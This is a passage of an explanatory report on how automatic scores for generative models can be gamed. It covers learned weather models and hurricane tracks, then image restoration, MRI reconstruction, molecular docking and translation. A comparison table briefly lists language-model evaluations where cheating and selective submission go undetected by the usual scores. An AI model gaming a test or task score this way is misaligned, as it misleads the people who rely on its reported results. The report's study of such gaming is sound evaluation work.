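For hurricane tracks, the score directly measures something users want to know. The National Hurricane Center forecasts the position of each storm's centre up to five days ahead. After the storm, analysts reconstruct its path, and the error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions as reconstructed. The Center also uses these errors to draw the cone on its public maps, sizing each circle along the track to contain two thirds of the official errors from the past five years. For Atlantic forecasts two days ahead, the 2026 circle has a radius of 62 nautical miles (115 km), which is 5 nautical miles less than in 2025.

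In preliminary comparisons from the 2025 Atlantic season, the mean of Google DeepMind's ensemble was more accurate than the other guidance. In the final verification, it still beat the official forecast up to four days ahead, but not at five. The table gives average errors in nautical miles, with the US physics-based model GFS for comparison.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind mean | Atlantic: GFS | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind mean |
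|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 46.0 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 78.9 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 128.6 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 221.3 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 362.3 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

For two-day forecasts in the Atlantic, DeepMind's error was 16% smaller than the official forecast's. The five-day averages are less certain because they rest on only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. DeepMind's model was again the most accurate for tracks in 2026 up to 6 September, according to preliminary data from a former branch chief at the Center (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026).

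The 2025 comparison includes only occasions when every model had a forecast. DeepMind's wasn't available for the first two Atlantic storms. For forecasts two days ahead, this and other gaps removed 13 of the 148 official forecasts. The official error averaged 53.4 nautical miles over all 148 and 49.2 over the remaining 135, so it must have averaged about 97 over the 13 missing cases. Those cases were unusually hard, but leaving them out probably didn't decide the result. DeepMind's mean would have lost its lead only if its error in those cases had averaged more than 178 nautical miles.

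The Center's forecasters could use DeepMind's forecasts, so the table doesn't show how people alone compare with a model. In a Q&A published by the National Weather Service (2026), Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science operations officer, says that staff and partners verified the new learned models thoroughly before using them for operational decisions. Forecasters then began using them as guidance during the season, as they gained experience. The forecasters therefore had the models' scores first, and the scores gave them a reason to trust the models.

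Averaging an ensemble distorts a storm track less than a rain map, because the average of several positions is still a position, but that position can be misleading. Suppose a hurricane is equally likely to reach land at either of two towns 200 nautical miles apart. The ensemble mean puts landfall halfway between them, where no member predicts it, and is always wrong by 100 nautical miles. A forecast that picks one town is wrong by either zero or 200, which also averages 100. The two forecasts have the same expected error, but neither shows that each town has a 50% chance of a direct hit.

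Accurate track forecasts don't guarantee accurate forecasts of wind strength either. Two days ahead, DeepMind's mean had a slightly smaller wind error than the official forecast in the Atlantic (12.3 knots against 13.1), but a larger one in the eastern Pacific (11.5 against 10.3). Human forecasters also seem to have an advantage when a storm strengthens by at least 30 knots in a day. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official forecasts of such rapid intensification had a better CSI than the models they tested over 2023–2025. That comparison included only storms that intensified rapidly, so it left out false alarms for other storms. But in the Atlantic, the official forecasts also had smaller wind errors at nearly all lead times when the sample included cases where rapid intensification was forecast but didn't happen.

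### Choosing a standard

A score is the better standard when users can state in advance what they need and someone can measure it, as with the position of a hurricane. It is also the only practical way to check calibration, which no expert can judge from a single forecast.

Experts are more useful than a score when a forecast has several faults that matter to different degrees. A rain map may have the right outline but the wrong intensity, or show the right storms in the wrong places, and a score's formula sets in advance how much each error counts. Forecasters can judge which error would matter more for the warning they have to write. They can also notice faults nobody thought to measure. Their rankings are most convincing when several forecasters judge the same events before seeing the outcomes, and when the cases were selected without regard to those outcomes.

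Neither a score for a model's maps nor a panel's ranking of them shows whether the model helps forecasters make better decisions. A weather service could test this by giving forecasters access to the model on randomly chosen shifts, then scoring the warnings they issue with and without it.

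## Which measures detect blurring, and can they be gamed too?

RMSE can improve as a forecast loses detail, and a panel of forecasters can look at only a few hundred maps. Meteorologists have therefore devised scores that measure loss of detail directly. Most of these scores are bad for a blurred map, but each is good for some other forecast that is no more useful than the blurred one.

### Power spectra

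The most direct test splits a map into waves of different lengths and adds up the energy at each length. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues divide the energy in each forecast by the energy in the matching analysis. If $r_i$ is the result for forecast $i$ at a given wavelength, the amplitude ratio over $N$ forecasts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_N}{N}}$$

An amplitude ratio of 1 means that features of that size have about the right strength, and 0.5 means they are half as strong as they should be. The effective resolution is the shortest wavelength at which the ratio is still acceptable, and what counts as acceptable is a matter of judgement. For the original GraphCast, Subich and colleagues set the limit at a 25% loss of energy, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

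The spectrum measures how strong the waves are but not where their crests lie. If the five cells of the earlier shower example form a loop, a 10 mm/h shower has the same spectrum in any of them, so the sharp guess always gets a perfect spectrum even though it puts the shower in the wrong cell four times in five. More generally, moving every wave in a perfect forecast by a random distance destroys all the skill but leaves the spectrum unchanged. For a wave of height $A$, the expected squared error is then $A^2$, twice the error from leaving the wave out. A forecaster could get much the same result by issuing the map from this date last year, which would also look realistic because it shows real weather.

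Real models also add detail in the wrong places, though to a lesser degree. Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast in stages, first on single six-hour steps and then on longer forecasts. After the first stage the model no longer blurred, but its five-day forecasts of 500 hPa height had a 12% worse CRPS than the original model's when both were scored as nine-forecast ensembles. It also had too much small-scale energy, so a developer who checked only for missing energy would have kept the worse model.

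Two faults can also cancel out in a spectrum. *FastNet* (2025), a second paper on the Met Office and Turing Institute model, measures the average gap between the logarithms of the forecast and true spectra. For some fields this error shrank as the forecast ran on, although blurring should make it grow. The network's internal mesh was adding false energy at wavelengths near 400 km. This energy grew with time and made up for the energy lost to blurring. When the developers scored only wavelengths longer than about 800 km, the error grew as expected.

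Some spectral tests divide each spectrum by its total energy before comparing them, so a forecast with every high and low at half strength would pass. *Generative Atmospheric Super-Resolution from Heterogeneous In Situ Observations through Composable Interfaces* (2026) uses such a test and states that the test measures neither the absolute amount of variation nor the positions of features.

Coherence, the correlation between forecast and truth at each scale, complements the amplitude ratio. Last year's map, used as a forecast, has an amplitude ratio near 1 but almost no coherence at small scales. *Learning to Advect* reports that the amplitude ratio and coherence nearly match in GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, as squared error favours, while the physics-based HRES keeps an amplitude ratio of about 1 at all scales.

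### Scores that tolerate small displacements

Neighbourhood scores address the double penalty by asking whether a forecast put about the right amount of rain near the right place. The best known is the fractions skill score (FSS). The evaluator picks a threshold, such as 5 mm/h, and a neighbourhood, such as a square of 3 by 3 cells. For each cell $i$, $f_i$ is the share of the surrounding neighbourhood where the forecast exceeds the threshold, and $x_i$ is the same share for the observations. Then

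$$\text{FSS}=1-\frac{\sum_i(f_i-x_i)^2}{\sum_i f_i^2+\sum_i x_i^2}$$

which runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose a shower fills one cell and the forecast puts it one cell too far east. With a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, the observed share is 1/9 in the nine cells around the true position, and the forecast share is 1/9 in the nine cells around the forecast position. Six cells are in both groups, so the shares differ only in the other six. The numerator is therefore the sum of six squared differences of 1/9, and the denominator is the sum of eighteen squared shares of 1/9, which gives an FSS of 1 − 6/18 = 0.67. The FSS rises to 0.80 with a 5 by 5 neighbourhood and falls to zero with a single cell, where the forecast gets the full double penalty. A blurred map that never reaches 5 mm/h scores zero at every neighbourhood size.

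With a single-cell neighbourhood, the FSS equals the F1 score, so it ranks forecasts exactly as CSI does and also rewards over-forecasting. In *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, Antonio (2026) shows that larger neighbourhoods reduce this reward but rarely remove it. He rewrites the score in terms of the mean and standard deviation of the shares and the correlation between forecast and observed shares, then varies one at a time to see where the score peaks.

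He does the same for the Brier divergence skill score, a newer, related score that compares the squared error of the shares with that of an independent reference forecast. The table shows the results of his formulas when the correlation is 0.5 and the standard deviation of the observed shares equals their mean. In each column, a value of 1 would mean that the score is best when the forecast matches reality.

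| | Best-scoring rain frequency | Gain in score | Best-scoring variation | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions skill score | 1.30 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Brier divergence skill score | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

A forecaster can raise the FSS by predicting rain 30% too often, and raise either score by making the forecast more uniform than the weather. The gains for the FSS are small here, but larger when the correlation is lower. The newer score has no bias towards extra rain, but it favours uniform forecasts as strongly as squared error does. Antonio acknowledges that a real change to a model would usually alter the mean, the variation and the correlation together, so these figures show the direction of the incentive better than its size.

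To stop over-forecasting, he recommends percentile thresholds. Instead of using a fixed threshold of 5 mm/h, the evaluator might count the wettest 5% of values in the forecast and the wettest 5% in the observations, so that both have the same rain frequency. This removes the reward for forecasting too much rain, but also any penalty for forecasting too much or too little. A forecast with half the true rainfall everywhere would get a perfect score.

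Antonio also suggests three scores from other fields, including the structural similarity index, which engineers use to judge images. Each has separate terms for errors in the mean, the variation and the correlation, so shrinking the variation worsens one term without improving the others.

Another approach treats the forecast values in a neighbourhood as an ensemble. Similarly, a forecaster who sees showers over a fifth of the county on a map may tell a caller that the chance of rain is about 20%. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, treat the forecast values in the cells around a weather station as equally likely and compute the threshold-weighted CRPS against the rain that the station measured. This emphasises heavy rain without creating a forecaster's dilemma.

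In the shower example, this reverses the ranking that squared error gave. The neighbourhood here is all five cells, each with a station, and the score is the plain CRPS. The sharp guess has one wet cell in five wherever it puts the shower, so every station gets a 20% chance of 10 mm/h. Its CRPS summed over the stations is 8.0, the best possible. The blurred map gives every station a 100% chance of 2 mm/h and scores 16, worse than the 10 for a dry map.

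Loveday and Hertneky applied the method to 973 forecasts over the United States from January 2022 to August 2024. They compared GraphCast, which has a grid spacing of about 25 km, with HRRR, a physics-based model with a 3 km grid. The ranking depended on the size of the neighbourhood. Enlarging it helped HRRR more than GraphCast on extreme rain, which would be expected if HRRR's storms were realistic but slightly misplaced. When the neighbourhoods covered nearly the same area for both models, HRRR was better at predicting extreme rain only at short lead times.

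An evaluator could therefore pick the neighbourhood size that favours a preferred model, so results for several sizes are more convincing than a result for one. The score for a station also doesn't depend on how the cells around it are arranged, so scattered wet cells score the same as a compact storm with the same values. Only the scores for other stations with overlapping neighbourhoods could differ between the two.

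### Objects and impossible weather

Object-based scores outline each connected area of rain above a threshold, then compare the outlined areas to measure the forecast's errors in structure, amplitude and location separately. The shower one cell too far east has only a location error. The blurred map has the right total but the wrong structure, because it shows a wide area of light rain instead of a small area of heavy rain. Three separate errors are closer to how the Met Office forecasters described their choices than any single number is.

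A bad forecast can still have zero error on any one measure. McGovern and colleagues evaluate forecasts of atmospheric rivers, long, narrow bands of moist air that bring heavy rain when they reach land. One of their measures is the distance between the centres of mass of the forecast and observed areas over land. A forecast that split one landfall into two equal ones, 300 km to either side, would have a distance of zero. They also measure how much the forecast and observed areas overlap, which would show the error. The two measures can give different results for real models too. Learned models beat HRES on overlap almost everywhere, but on distance they were better in North America and worse in Europe and Australia, perhaps because those regions had few cases.

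Falsification tests check whether the forecast weather is physically possible. The simplest test is for negative rain, which some learned models produce. It is also the easiest to pass, because a developer can replace every negative value with zero. Loveday and Hertneky did this to GraphCast's output before scoring it and rightly call it trivial. The replacement doesn't improve the model's representation of rain, and it slightly raises the total forecast rainfall because negative values no longer offset small positive ones.

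Tests of whether different fields fit together are harder to satisfy by adjusting a forecast afterwards. For example, a deeper low usually brings stronger winds. *FastNet* reports that in three-day forecasts of intense storms, the version trained on squared error more often made the central pressure too low and the winds too weak. After retraining to preserve the spectrum, the model tended to make the lows too shallow and the winds too weak, which is at least consistent, though the differences were subtle. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues plan to check whether energy balances in the WP-MIP forecasts, but they note that even established physics-based models struggle to balance it.

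Making a forecast more realistic can also make it less accurate. When the FastNet developers calculated winds from the model's pressure fields, they found a honeycomb pattern that matched the model's internal mesh. Adding the slopes of each field to the training loss removed the pattern. But it also worsened the RMSE and, in long-range forecasts of Storm Ciarán in November 2023, shifted the storm's centre well to the west of its true position. The new version would do better on a falsification test, but its forecasts of the storm might be less useful to people on the French coast.

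No test of this kind can show that a forecast is good. Last year's map would pass all of them.

### Training on the measure

Developers can also change the training loss. Subich and colleagues separated amplitude errors from position errors in the loss to restore GraphCast's fine detail.

Sharper forecasts have to cost something in RMSE. Set the true variance at some scale to 1 and let $\rho$ be the coherence. The blurred forecast with the lowest error has amplitude $\rho$ and a squared error of $1-\rho^2$. Raising the amplitude to 1 without improving the coherence gives $2(1-\rho)$. The RMSE therefore rises by a factor of

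$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

The increase in RMSE is under 3% at a coherence of 0.9 and 15% at 0.5, and it approaches 41% as the coherence falls to zero. The large scales hold most of the variance and are the most predictable, so the overall increase should be modest. *FastNet* used a version of the same loss and reports that RMSE rose by only a few percent.

Subich and colleagues found that the RMSE of nine-forecast averages changed little, while their CRPS improved. Some of that improvement may have come from the new model having had more training than the original, so they also gave GraphCast the same extra training with the older losses. The table shows the CRPS for the 500 hPa height field five days ahead, in the paper's units.

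| Version of GraphCast | CRPS | Keeps fine detail? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3 | no |
| Extra training on squared error | 82.1 | no |
| Extra training on absolute error | 80.6 | slightly more |
| Extra training on the new loss | 80.5 | yes |

More than half of the improvement came from the extra training alone, and absolute error did practically as well as the new loss. The new loss's advantage was the detail. For rain, it made the CRPS worse at short range. Subich and colleagues attribute this to the waves, which describe rain poorly because it is often zero, never negative and concentrated in small areas.

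The new loss can be gamed too. Suppose half the variance at some scale is predictable. The table compares four forecasts on several measures, including the symmetric bounded efficiency, another score Antonio suggests. Lower is better in the two error columns.

| Forecast | Amplitude ratio | Coherence | Squared error | New loss | Symmetric bounded efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic draw from the possible outcomes | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
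| Conditional mean | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Conditional mean, scaled up | 1 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Realistic map from the wrong day | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The third forecast amplifies the blurred map's highs and lows until the total energy is right. It matches or beats the realistic draw in every column, even though it isn't realistic. It makes a storm whose position is certain too strong, and it leaves showers whose positions are uncertain blurred but more intense. Even the plain conditional mean beats the realistic draw on the new loss and on the symmetric bounded efficiency. These measures still reward averaging, although they no longer reward weakening a forecast.

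It isn't clear how far the retrained GraphCast behaves like the third forecast. In a forecast of Storm Eunice, the retrained model's features smaller than about 800 km closely resembled the original model's but were stronger, as they would be if simply scaled up. But the retrained model also gave tropical cyclones about the right strength without making other winds too strong at weather stations, which scaling alone would probably not do.

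Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*, tried to improve the loss by using wavelets, short ripples confined to one place, instead of waves that cover the whole map. The amplitude part of their loss still adds up energy over the whole region, so too much in one place can offset too little in another, but the part that penalises misplaced features compares forecast and truth locally. They trained three versions of a model with a 1.5 km grid over the UK, one on squared error, one on a wave version of the loss and one on the wavelet version, and tested them on 2023 data.

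The wave version recovered some of the lost detail but was noticeably less accurate point by point. The wavelet version recovered more, with an RMSE only slightly above that of the model trained on squared error. Its spectrum is weak evidence of better forecasts, because it was trained to match something very similar. Independent checks at 24 hours are stronger evidence: it had a higher FSS than both rivals for most thresholds and neighbourhoods, and its range of rain rates was closer to radar observations. All three versions still underpredicted the heaviest rain.

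### Several measures at once

A set of measures is harder to game than one if the measures fail in different ways. Amplitude ratio and coherence work well together because blurring lowers the first and scrambling positions lowers the second. But neither detects the scaled-up mean, and adding squared error or the symmetric bounded efficiency doesn't help, because those scores combine much the same quantities. A developer could therefore report all five columns of the table and still prefer the wrong forecast. The neighbourhood CRPS would penalise the scaling. In the five-cell example, scaling the flat 2 mm/h map up to 4 mm/h worsens the CRPS from 16 to 22.

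If an evaluator averages the measures, a model can make up for poor realism with a very low RMSE. Requiring a minimum on each measure prevents this. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues take this second view for WP-MIP and treat competitive standard scores as necessary but not sufficient. However, minimums give developers no reason to do better than just pass.

Public benchmarks make gaming more of a concern because they let anyone compare models, and developers work on whatever is compared. WeatherBench 2 is now close to a standard for global learned models. According to McGovern and colleagues, it works well for large-scale weather but has no case studies and doesn't cover the range of dangerous weather. Subich and colleagues add that its method may reward better-tuned smoothing as if it were skill, even though it can compare forecasts on a coarse grid. Coarsening hides differences in fine detail,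 but by day five the original GraphCast's forecasts had lost a quarter of their energy at 1,250 km, a loss that a coarse grid still shows.

Extreme Weather Bench, the benchmark from McGovern and colleagues, uses different measures for each hazard. For heatwaves, it includes the error in the highest overnight minimum, because people die when nights stay too hot for them to cool down. For outbreaks of severe storms, it includes the CSI of the area at risk. To discourage exaggeration, it adds marginal days, when the weather came close to being dangerous. Learned models had a better CSI and false alarm ratio than HRES on outbreak days, but they generally predicted too much severe weather on marginal days.

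The benchmark has marginal cases for heat, cold and severe storms, but not for tropical cyclones or atmospheric rivers. All 98 of its cyclones reached land, so a model that forecast too many landfalls would not be penalised for the extra ones. The list of events is also public, and McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that some recent models train on the whole ERA5 archive, including the test years. They ask developers to exclude those years from training, but developers who didn't would have an advantage on a leaderboard.

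WP-MIP partly addresses this problem. Its organisers collected the forecasts first and are developing many of the measures afterwards, including those based on forecasters' blind ratings. Institutions can add new forecasts to the archive but can't change the old ones, so nobody could have tuned those forecasts to measures that didn't yet exist. The organisers also provide analyses from five weather centres, so that no model gains from being scored only against its own centre's analysis. This protection won't last, because the organisers expect future models to train on data from 2024, the year all the forecasts cover. They say later rounds may need a different design.

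## Do generative models in other fields show the same gap?

Training or selecting a model on a score can remove properties that the score doesn't measure. This explanation for blurred rain maps depends little on the atmosphere, so if it is right, similar failures should appear wherever developers judge generative models by an automatic score. Researchers have looked for them in at least five other fields. In one, medical scans, the score agreed with experts better than the weather evidence would suggest.

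| Field | Usual score | Property left unmeasured | Typical failure | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image restoration | Pixel-by-pixel error | The result looks like a real photograph | Blur | Viewers who try to tell real images from restored ones |
| Medical scans | Similarity to a complete scan | Every small detail comes from the patient | Missing lesions, invented vessels | Radiologists |
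| Molecular docking | Distance from the true position | The molecule can exist | Stretched bonds, colliding atoms | Rules from chemistry and physics |
| Machine translation | A learned metric | A higher score means a better translation | Gains that other metrics don't confirm | Human annotators |
| Language models | Tasks completed or votes won | The system kept to the rules, and the developer published every result | Cheating, selective submission | Evaluators who look for it |

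### Image restoration

An image restoration program estimates an original photograph from a noisy, blurred or shrunken copy. To test one, developers damage a good photograph, restore it and compare the result with the original. A common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which converts MSE to decibels, a logarithmic scale, and reverses it so that higher is better. Many originals could have produced the same damaged copy. As with rain maps, the average of these possible originals is blurry but has the lowest expected MSE.

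Researchers commonly blamed MSE for this and kept searching for a score closer to human vision. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that no score of this kind can remove the problem in general. Their theorem relates distortion to realism. Distortion is the average difference between the restored image $\hat X$ and the original $X$, on any measure $\Delta$ that is zero for a perfect copy. Realism is measured by $d$, the distance between the distribution of restored images and the distribution of real ones, and a smaller $d$ means more realism. For one common choice of $d$, an ideal judge who sees a single image, equally likely to be real or restored, identifies it correctly with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12 d$, so the judge can only guess when $d$ is zero.

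The best realism available to a program whose distortion is at most $D$ is

$$P(D)=\min\, d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D$$

Allowing more distortion never rules out a method that was available before, so $P$ cannot rise as $D$ grows. The curve is also convex for most choices of $d$, because a program that tosses a coin to choose between two restoration methods has the average of their distortions and at most the average of their $d$ values. A convex curve that never rises keeps falling until it reaches zero. Perfect realism therefore becomes possible at some level of distortion, and below that level every further reduction in distortion makes the results less realistic. A given reduction sacrifices the most realism where distortion is already lowest.

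Blau and Michaeli show that even if the restoration with the lowest error is perfectly realistic for a particular problem, an arbitrarily small change to the images or the damage can make it less so. Choosing the single most likely image avoids averaging, but it doesn't help either. They made a picture from 100 small tiles, mostly handwritten digits with a few blanks, and added noise. The lowest-MSE restoration was a blur. The most likely restoration filled up with blank tiles as the noise increased, much as the map of most likely rain rates lost its showers.

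The theorem sets a limit on what any program could do, but it doesn't show that a particular program has reached that limit. A program well short of it can still improve in accuracy and realism together. The theorem also doesn't fix how much accuracy must be lost to gain realism, which depends on the measure. For MSE, perfect realism never requires more than double the lowest possible error, the same factor as for a realistic weather forecast, and it can require much less. If the original is a single number, and both it and the noise have bell-shaped distributions, scaling up the conditional mean is enough for perfect realism. When half the variance is predictable, this raises the MSE only from 0.50 to 0.59, as for the scaled-up forecast in the earlier comparison. A program could also achieve perfect realism without being accurate, by returning random photographs, just as a forecaster could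 by issuing last year's map.

Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold. They measured distortion in six ways, and realism with an automatic score computed from the enlarged image alone. No program had both the best realism and the lowest distortion on any of the six measures. The most realistic programs had an RMSE nearly $\sqrt2$ times the lowest. People in an earlier study had rated one generative program, SRGAN, as superb, but it did not score as well on any of the six distortion measures.

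They recommend always reporting one measure of each kind, which work together much like amplitude ratio and coherence for weather maps. But the realism score is also a formula, so a developer could train a model on it. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) says that many older attempts to measure visual quality without a reference had limited success. It also describes how the theory has since spread to image compression, where file size is also part of the trade-off.

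### Medical scans

Blau and Michaeli name medical imaging as a field where accuracy may matter more than visual quality. An MRI scanner collects its measurements one line at a time. Skipping three of every four lines makes the scan about four times faster, and a network trained on complete scans fills in the missing data.

New York University and Facebook AI Research ran public contests for such networks, the fastMRI challenges, in 2019 and 2020. The organisers deleted lines from complete scans and scored each reconstruction against the complete picture using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for a perfect match. The entries with the highest SSIM then went to a panel of radiologists, who chose the winners.

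Knoll, Murrell and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition*, describe the first contest, on knee scans, with seven radiologists. In a simplified track that used data from one simulated detector, SSIM and RMSE favoured different entries:

| Radiologists' order | Average rank | SSIM (higher is better) | RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
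| First | 1.29 | 0.754 | 0.031 |
| Second | 2.57 | 0.750 | 0.031 |
| Third | 2.71 | 0.751 | 0.030 |
| Fourth | 3.43 | 0.751 | 0.029 |

The entry the radiologists ranked last had the best RMSE, while their first choice had the best SSIM. In the eightfold track, their first choice also had the best RMSE and PSNR. In the realistic fourfold track, all four finalists had an SSIM of 0.927 or 0.928, and the radiologists were split too, with three ranking one entry first and the other four ranking it last. Knoll and colleagues count this as a success for SSIM, because the entries were probably about equally good and the radiologists differed in taste.

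The 2020 contest used brain scans, and six radiologists ranked them by how well they showed disease. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020) report in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* that in 16 of 18 cases the finalist with the highest SSIM also received the best ranking. All five finalist teams had trained their networks on SSIM or a loss that included a version of it. Training on a score therefore doesn't always make it diverge from expert judgement.

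The agreement in 16 out of 18 cases is less impressive than it sounds, because one team won all three tracks on both SSIM and the radiologists' rankings, so most of those cases repeat a single result. For second and third place, where SSIM differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, the radiologists reversed the order in two of the three tracks. They also saw only entries already chosen by SSIM score, so they couldn't pick out a good reconstruction that had scored poorly. Ranking first also didn't mean that a scan was usable, since several radiologists said that none of the eightfold reconstructions would be acceptable.

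The contests also produced a clear case of gaming. The complete scans contained noise in the air around the head or knee, and SSIM treated this noise as part of the correct image. One team in 2020 set the air to nearly zero, which lowered its SSIM by about 0.3 for a difference with no clinical meaning. A team in 2019 had used a separate network to add the noise back, which could raise its score without making the scan any more useful to a doctor. When Muckley and colleagues removed the background from the comparison, the ranking changed little, though a different team would have reached one of the finals.

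Missing detail is a more serious problem, because the score and the ranking can both overlook it. In 2019 a small bony growth was invisible in all the top fourfold reconstructions of one knee, and a torn meniscus was invisible in all the top eightfold reconstructions of another. (Any method might have lost those details at such speeds, as Knoll and colleagues point out, so they may not be a fault of learning.)

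Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* how little an average changes after such a loss. Under their assumptions about the error, erasing a small stroke of 100 mm³, the volume of a cube less than 5 mm across, lowers the PSNR of a brain scan by about 0.03 decibels, which is a 0.7% rise in MSE. The four fastMRI finalists that the radiologists couldn't separate differed in PSNR by up to 0.19 decibels. Those were knee scans, so the comparison is rough, but the effect of a lost stroke on PSNR would probably be hard to distinguish from unimportant differences between models.

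Networks also add false features. Muckley and colleagues show one reconstruction with a false blood vessel, another with a bright line that looks like a fluid-filled cleft, and a third with a brain fold that wasn't there. In some cases a network had turned an abnormality into normal-looking anatomy. These images had high SSIM. False features may be more dangerous to a patient than blurring, because a radiologist who sees a smudge may ask for another scan but has no such prompt when a false vessel looks sharp.

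In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) deliberately provoked the fault by adding imperceptible noise to the scanner data, which made two standard networks draw a line that wasn't in the original. PSNR, SSIM and a version of RMSE could not reliably identify the altered reconstructions. Because the researchers designed the noise to cause this error, the experiment doesn't indicate how often networks invent detail in hospital use.

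Few studies would detect either fault. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found only 18 that recorded both an image score and a radiologist's assessment of the same data. Of the studies using generative methods, 39% mentioned invented detail but only 11% had radiologists look at the results. These counts are minimums because many come from titles and abstracts.

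Radiologists' ratings don't settle every case, because radiologists can disagree with each other. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models through Large-Scale Pre-training* (2026), two neuroradiologists rated standard scans and faster scans reconstructed from half the data, without knowing which were which. For freedom from noise, the first rated the standard scans lower than the faster ones (4.2 out of 5 against 4.7), while the second rated them higher (4.9 against 4.4). Both differences were statistically significant. The second reader saw only 21 of the 80 patients, which may explain part of the disagreement.

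Mai and colleagues recommend an older method from imaging science that measures how reliably an observer, either a person or a mathematical model, can detect a specified lesion. This directly measures detectability, which an average over millions of pixels hides, but someone has to choose the lesions in advance.

### Molecular docking

Docking programs predict how a small molecule, such as a possible drug, sits inside a protein. The usual score is the root-mean-square distance between the predicted positions of the molecule's atoms and their positions in a crystal structure. A prediction counts as a success if this distance is below 2 ångströms (Å), or two ten-millionths of a millimetre.

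Conventional programs mostly rotate the molecule's flexible bonds and penalise collisions, so their predictions are nearly always chemically possible, and the score didn't need to include a test for this. A learned model may place atoms more freely, and because the score is an average, it can stay low even when one atom is badly misplaced. If 24 of a molecule's 25 atoms are placed perfectly and the last is 3 Å from its correct position, twice the length of a typical carbon bond, the root-mean-square distance is still only 0.6 Å.

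A model scored on squared error can do best by predicting an impossible molecule. Suppose a ring may have flipped over, so that a chlorine atom is equally likely to be on either side of it. Placing the atom at the average of the two positions gives the lowest expected squared error, but that point is almost on top of one of the ring's carbon atoms.

Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, wrote a set of automatic tests for such faults. The tests check, for example, that bond lengths are within 25% of the normal range, that certain rings are flat and that the molecule doesn't overlap the protein by more than 7.5% of its volume. At these settings nearly all the real crystal structures pass. Buttenschoen and colleagues applied the tests to five learned methods and two conventional ones on 85 well-known cases:

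| Method | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and physically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Gold (conventional) | 67% | 64% |
| AutoDock Vina (conventional) | 58% | 56% |
| DiffDock (learned) | 72% | 47% |
| TankBind (learned) | 59% | 5.9% |
| Uni-Mol (learned) | 45% | 12% |

DiffDock ranked first on distance alone but third when the tests were included. It generates its predictions by diffusion and still produced collisions, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

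The learned methods had trained on many of those 85 cases. On 308 newer ones that none of them had trained on, DiffDock's success rate was 38% by distance alone, according to *TEMPL*, and 12% with the tests. AutoDock Vina's rates were 60% and 58%. Distance alone therefore revealed DiffDock's weakness on unfamiliar proteins, but made the gap between the two programs look much smaller. Buttenschoen and colleagues then adjusted the predicted molecules with a standard physical model of the forces between atoms. This repaired many of them, but DiffDock still did worse than both conventional programs.

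Newer models, which predict the protein's shape and the molecule's position together (co-folding), do much better. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* found that such models beat both conventional programs and earlier learned ones on 130 of the PoseBusters cases. *Pearl* (2025), a paper by the developers of one such model, reports that the model places 85.1% of molecules within 2 Å, and 84.7% when they must also pass the tests, so the gap that DiffDock showed has practically closed.

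But those percentages count a success if any of five attempts is right. *AtomSteer* (2026) rightly calls such a figure an oracle statistic, because picking the right attempt requires knowing the answer, which a chemist with a new protein doesn't know. With one attempt chosen at random, Pearl's lead over AlphaFold 3, the best-known co-folding model, shrinks from 40% to 8%, which implies a success rate of about 65%.

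The tests can mislead too. *Pearl* reports that 60.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions are both close and valid, while *Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection* (2025) reports that only 48% are valid. Every prediction that is close and valid is also valid, so the two figures can't describe the same predictions under the same test, and a claim of validity means little without the list of checks. The second paper's model forces every prediction to satisfy its checks, so it scores 100%, and the test no longer separates good predictions from bad ones among models built this way. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026), whose model passes the PoseBusters tests about 90% of the time, found that the tests also wrongly reject some accurate predictions in which the molecule binds closely to a metal or other ion.

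Some evaluators have responded by tightening the criteria. *AtomSteer* adds separate tests of whether each part of the molecule has the correct left- or right-handed form. Others still rely on distance. *Cross-docking and redocking reveal distinct determinants of success* reports that the co-folding models AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 outperformed physics-based docking on three proteins, judged by the closest prediction. *NextTopDocker*, a large benchmark that requires both closeness and validity, reports limitations in current end-to-end learned docking and better results from hybrid methods.

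### Machine translation

Translation metrics usually compare a system's output with a human translation. Older ones count shared words or letters, while newer ones, such as COMET and BLEURT, are neural networks trained to predict human ratings.

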